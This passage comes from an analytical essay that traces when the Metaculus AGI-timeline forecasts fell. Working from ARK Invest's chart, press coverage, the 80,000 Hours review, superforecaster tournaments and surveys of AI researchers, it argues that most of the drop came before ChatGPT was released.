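When people noticed the drop in spring 2022, ChatGPT had not been released, so they gave other explanations. Leong expected that recent papers had caused the April fall. In May, Brett Winton, director of research at the investment firm ARK Invest, tweeted that the estimated time to AGI had fallen by 60–70% in two months, according to TipRanks' *Cathie Wood Trolled for Her Tweet on General AI*. ARK's chief executive, Cathie Wood, replied on 22 May, and The Deep Dive's *Another Wrong Call In The Making* (2022) connected the exchange with the excitement over Gato. Winton's percentage best fits the weak question, where the estimated time remaining fell from about 20 years in early April to about six in June. TipRanks attributed the fall to "chaotic macroeconomic conditions", which makes little sense for either question and probably misreports something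 in the tweet.

ARK therefore knew about the drop six months before ChatGPT existed. Twenty months later it published a chart that could easily lead a hasty reader to conclude that ChatGPT had caused the drop.

### ARK's chart

ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2024*, a research report for investors, came out on 31 January 2024. It charts how the forecast number of years until AGI changed over time, using Metaculus data as of 3 January. The chart shows the forecast falling from 80 years to 50, 34, 18 and then 8. Four labels mark the launch or announcement of GPT-3, LaMDA 2 (a Google conversational system), ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 80 is an average for the period before GPT-3, and the other four figures pair naturally with the labels in date order.

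| Label | Date of the event | ARK's years remaining | Forecast date this implies | Nearest recorded forecast on the strong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average before GPT-3 | before late May 2020 | 80 | about 2100 | none, question not yet open |
| GPT-3 | late May 2020 | 50 | about 2070 | none, question not yet open |
| LaMDA 2 | May 2022 | 34 | about 2056 | 2045 on 20 April 2022 |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | 18 | about 2040 | 2040 in November 2022 |
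| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 8 | about 2031 | about 2033 on 24 March 2023 |

The record supports pairing ChatGPT with the 18. Just before the release, the forecast on the strong question was 2040, which was 18 years away. If the 34 belonged to ChatGPT instead, the forecast in November 2022 would have been about 2056, sixteen years later than any forecast recorded that autumn. The forecast had therefore already fallen from 34 years to 18 when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the label for ChatGPT comes at the end of that fall.

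ARK's figure of 34 years is harder to match to a date. The strong question's forecast had already reached 2045, or 23 years away, three weeks before Google presented LaMDA 2 on 11 May 2022. A wait of 34 years fits the first months of 2022 much better, and it agrees with The Decoder's figure of mid-2057 for the forecast before the plunge. Perhaps ARK averaged over some period, as it did for the 80-year figure, or placed the label only approximately. The 8-year figure also fits the summer of 2023 better than the day of GPT-4's release.

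Nobody forecast the two earliest figures on the strong question, which opened three months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. According to a note under the chart, ARK Invest derived some of the values from forecasts for "a weaker benchmark", which must be the weak question. The note gives no formula. The weak question's forecast in early 2020 was 2050, about 30 years away, so ARK would have had to multiply the wait by about 2.7 to get 80 years. That multiplier is within the range seen during 2022, when the strong question's wait was between about 1.8 and 3.4 times the weak question's, but the ends of that range would have given 54 and 102 years. The top of ARK's line therefore depends on an assumption about how the two questions relate, applied to a forecast that had only about 20 contributors.

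ARK also used a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios rather than equal numbers of years. A fall from 8 years to 7 takes up as much height as a fall from 80 to 70, so the scale changes which step looks biggest.

| Step | Fall in years | Share of the height of ARK's axis, which runs from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 50 | 30 | 10% |
| 50 to 34 | 16 | 8% |
| 34 to 18 | 16 | 14% |
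| 18 to 8 | 10 | 18% |

The last of the four steps, which follows ChatGPT's label, is the largest on ARK's logarithmic scale but would be the smallest on an ordinary one. A good argument for the logarithmic scale is that a small change in opinion moves a distant median by many years. But the scale also magnifies the effect of time passing once the date is near, and a reader who doesn't notice the scale will think the forecast fell by more years in the step after ChatGPT than in any earlier one.

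The labels on ARK's chart give the dates of product releases, not the causes of revisions, and its title is about forecasters having underestimated the pace of AI. Usman Salis treated the releases as causes in a short summary for the site Aigazine, writing that the data "link each revision to a specific product release". He wrote that GPT-3 brought the expected wait for AGI down from about fifty years to the mid-thirties, and that Google's conversational agents and ChatGPT "pushed it lower still". Metaculus' data contain dates and forecasts but no product releases. ARK added those, and its chart can show only whether a revision came before or after a release; the fall to 18 years came before ChatGPT was released.

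Salis made two other mistakes that suggest a quick reading. Salis dated the 80-year forecast to 2019, before Metaculus had opened either question. Salis also misdescribed the two continuations that ARK drew beyond 2024, one for a "well-tuned" forecast and one in which the past error continues, by writing that the line flattens if forecasters stop revising. If the forecast date stays the same, the years remaining still fall by one every year, so on a logarithmic scale the line gets steeper as the date approaches. It would be flatter than the 2022 drop only at first.

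### Comparing one year with the next

ARK at least showed the whole path of the forecast, whereas The Decoder only compared the 2023 forecasts with those from about a year earlier. It reported that the forecast for the strong question had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031, and the forecast for the weak question from October 2042 to January 2026. A reader who knows that ChatGPT came out during that year will naturally credit it with the whole change.

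If the article dates from July 2023, when the Lifeboat Foundation reposted it, both starting points are wrong. Over that year the forecast for the strong question moved by about six and a half years rather than 25, and the forecast for the weak question by about three rather than 17.

However, the article may be older than the repost. It mentions Microsoft researchers who saw a glimpse of AGI in GPT-4, an opinion they published in late March 2023. In the first days of April, a writer could correctly have said that the forecast was October 2042 "a year ago", because the weak question's plunge was only just beginning in early April 2022. By late April 2023, the same sentence would have been wrong by about ten years.

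Even with the correct starting forecasts, comparing only the start and end of the one-year period would mislead readers, because it makes separate drops in spring 2022 and early 2023 look like one. The forecast moved nearly 26 years earlier, from mid-2057 to October 2031, but more than 17 years of that change had happened by November 2022. The Decoder's summary box went further, reporting that the weak question's date had moved 25 years in one year, although the body of the article gives that as the change since early 2020.

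The Decoder said the cause was probably recent advances, "especially in language models", and did not specifically credit ChatGPT. That explanation is reasonable for both drops, since Chinchilla and PaLM are language models too. But the only language model The Decoder named was GPT-4, and few readers in 2023 would have thought of Chinchilla.

A table in Longterm Wiki similarly places a 15-year fall in ChatGPT's first year, because it gives only one Metaculus median per year, 2055 for 2022 and 2040 for 2023. Both medians could be accurate for January of those years, but the forecast was already 2040 in the autumn of 2022, and by late March 2023 it was about 2033. The table also lists a Metaculus median for 2018, two years before either question opened. Its figure for 2026, November 2027, is close to the weak question's date and years earlier than any recorded that year for the strong question.

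### "From 50 years to five"

Todd (2025) wrote in a graph caption that the Metaculus estimate had "plummeted from 50 years to five years" in four years. The caption appeared in *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?*, the original version of 80,000 Hours' review of expert forecasts. Longterm Wiki repeats the line.

The figure of five years is about right. The review gives a median of 2031 as of December 2024, which was more than six years away, but by February 2025 the forecast on the strong question was April 2030, just over five years away. The caption calls the estimate a mean, while the text calls it a median. This is a slip, but the two are very different on a question that runs to 2199. A few forecasters who put much of their probability in the next century can make the mean decades later while hardly affecting the median.

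The 50-year figure for 2020 is doubtful. No dated reading from that year supports it, and the line fitted to the question's history starts at only 34 years. The figure may have come from the data series in ARK's chart, which also shows 50 years in 2020. If the graph in the 80,000 Hours review used that series, its starting point was converted from forecasts on the weak question rather than taken from forecasts on the strong one.

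The caption doesn't mention ChatGPT, and by its numbers most of the fall came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The forecast had dropped from 50 years away in 2020 to 17 by then, and it reached 5 by early 2025, so 33 of the 45 years of decline came before the release. With a starting point of 34 years instead, it was 17 of 29. The drop after the release was larger in proportion, since the forecast fell to less than a third of its November 2022 length, compared with about a third of its 2020 length before the release. But that later drop took a little over two years, during which GPT-4 and several other releases also came out.

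80,000 Hours has since updated the review's text to give the February 2026 median of 2033, seven years away, but the caption still gives five years.

### Superforecasters and researchers

The same review does mention ChatGPT in discussing superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Todd gives their estimates less weight partly because they made them in 2022, before ChatGPT "caused many people to shorten their estimates". A reply under *The case for AGI by 2030*, evidently also by Todd, describes a "dramatic shortening in timelines due to chatGPT".

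The superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which lasted four months and closed on 31 October 2022. Hadshar reports that their median date for advanced AI was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. On the day the tournament closed, the forecast on Metaculus's strong question was 2040. Neither group had seen ChatGPT, so it cannot explain the 20-year difference.

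The superforecasters and Metaculus disagreed by more than 20 years, because the superforecasters gave a later date for easier criteria. According to the review, the tournament used the same definition of AGI as Metaculus's strong question, except that it replaced the model Ferrari task with *Montezuma's Revenge*, which is easier. The tournament ran after Chinchilla, PaLM and Gato came out that spring, so the superforecasters also had that evidence. Some teams listed other forecasts' recent move to earlier dates as an argument for shorter timelines, but the superforecasters' median was still 2060.

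ChatGPT may have changed the tournament participants' minds afterwards. The organisers surveyed them between November 2022 and February 2023, so some answered after its release, but most of the AI questions used new definitions and can't be compared with the tournament's. One question that did appear both times asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, which many people expect only if AI becomes extremely capable. The superforecasters' median probability was 2.75% in the tournament and 3% in the survey, while the experts' fell from 17% to 10%. These results show no sign of a dramatic shift, but they are weak evidence because many more people answered the second time and some of them did so before ChatGPT came out.

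Todd's remark was about people in general, but it is more accurate for AI researchers. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 738 AI researchers in the summer of 2022, when they could already have read about all four of the spring's systems. Their median date for high-level machine intelligence was about 2060. In October 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers nearly the same questions, and the median was 2047. 80,000 Hours reports this 13-year shift, but Dilmegani's *AGI/Singularity* lists the earlier median as 2059, which would make the shift 12 years.

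So the large shift in the researchers' forecast came after ChatGPT, unlike the one on Metaculus. Some of the shift may be due to GPT-4 or to a change in who answered. The answers also depend heavily on wording. In 2023 the median researcher expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but didn't expect all jobs to be automated until 2116. That 69-year gap is much larger than the 13-year shift, although the shift compares answers to the same question.

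Dilmegani's page, updated in November 2026, says near the top that the "AGI timeline shortened after ChatGPT launch". This is true for the researchers but incomplete for Metaculus, and the page's figures don't show even the part that is true. Its only Metaculus figure from 2022 is 2035, which comes from the question about what top forecasters would say that July. The page gives 2033 for the strong question in August 2026, so the forecast appears to have hardly moved.

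### An easy mistake to make

Of these retellings, only Salis's presents ChatGPT as a cause of the fall on Metaculus. Other writers and speakers may well have made the claim outright, but readers can also infer it from accurate statements. Todd's remark that ChatGPT shortened many people's timelines is fair, and the Metaculus forecast did fall steeply between 2020 and 2025. Someone who reads both points in one article will probably conclude that ChatGPT caused the fall.

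The clearest evidence against the connection is old and obscure. A New Savanna blog post from nine days after ChatGPT's release found little effect. In the comments on Leong's March 2023 post, people looking at a plot of the strong question said its steep fall began in December 2021 or early 2022, long before ChatGPT. The blog post and the comments predate ARK's chart and Todd's review, so they don't correct either one, and readers of the chart or the review would have no reason to look for them.

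Forecasters on Metaculus had been reading the AI papers, and their date for the strong question had already made its biggest move by June 2022. Someone who checked the question once a year would have seen only that the date went from the mid-2050s in January 2022 to around 2040 a year later. ChatGPT is the only AI release from that year that most people can name, since the public could not try Chinchilla or PaLM. Many people also remember changing their own view of AI when they first used ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23, so they naturally assume that the forecasters changed their minds then too.
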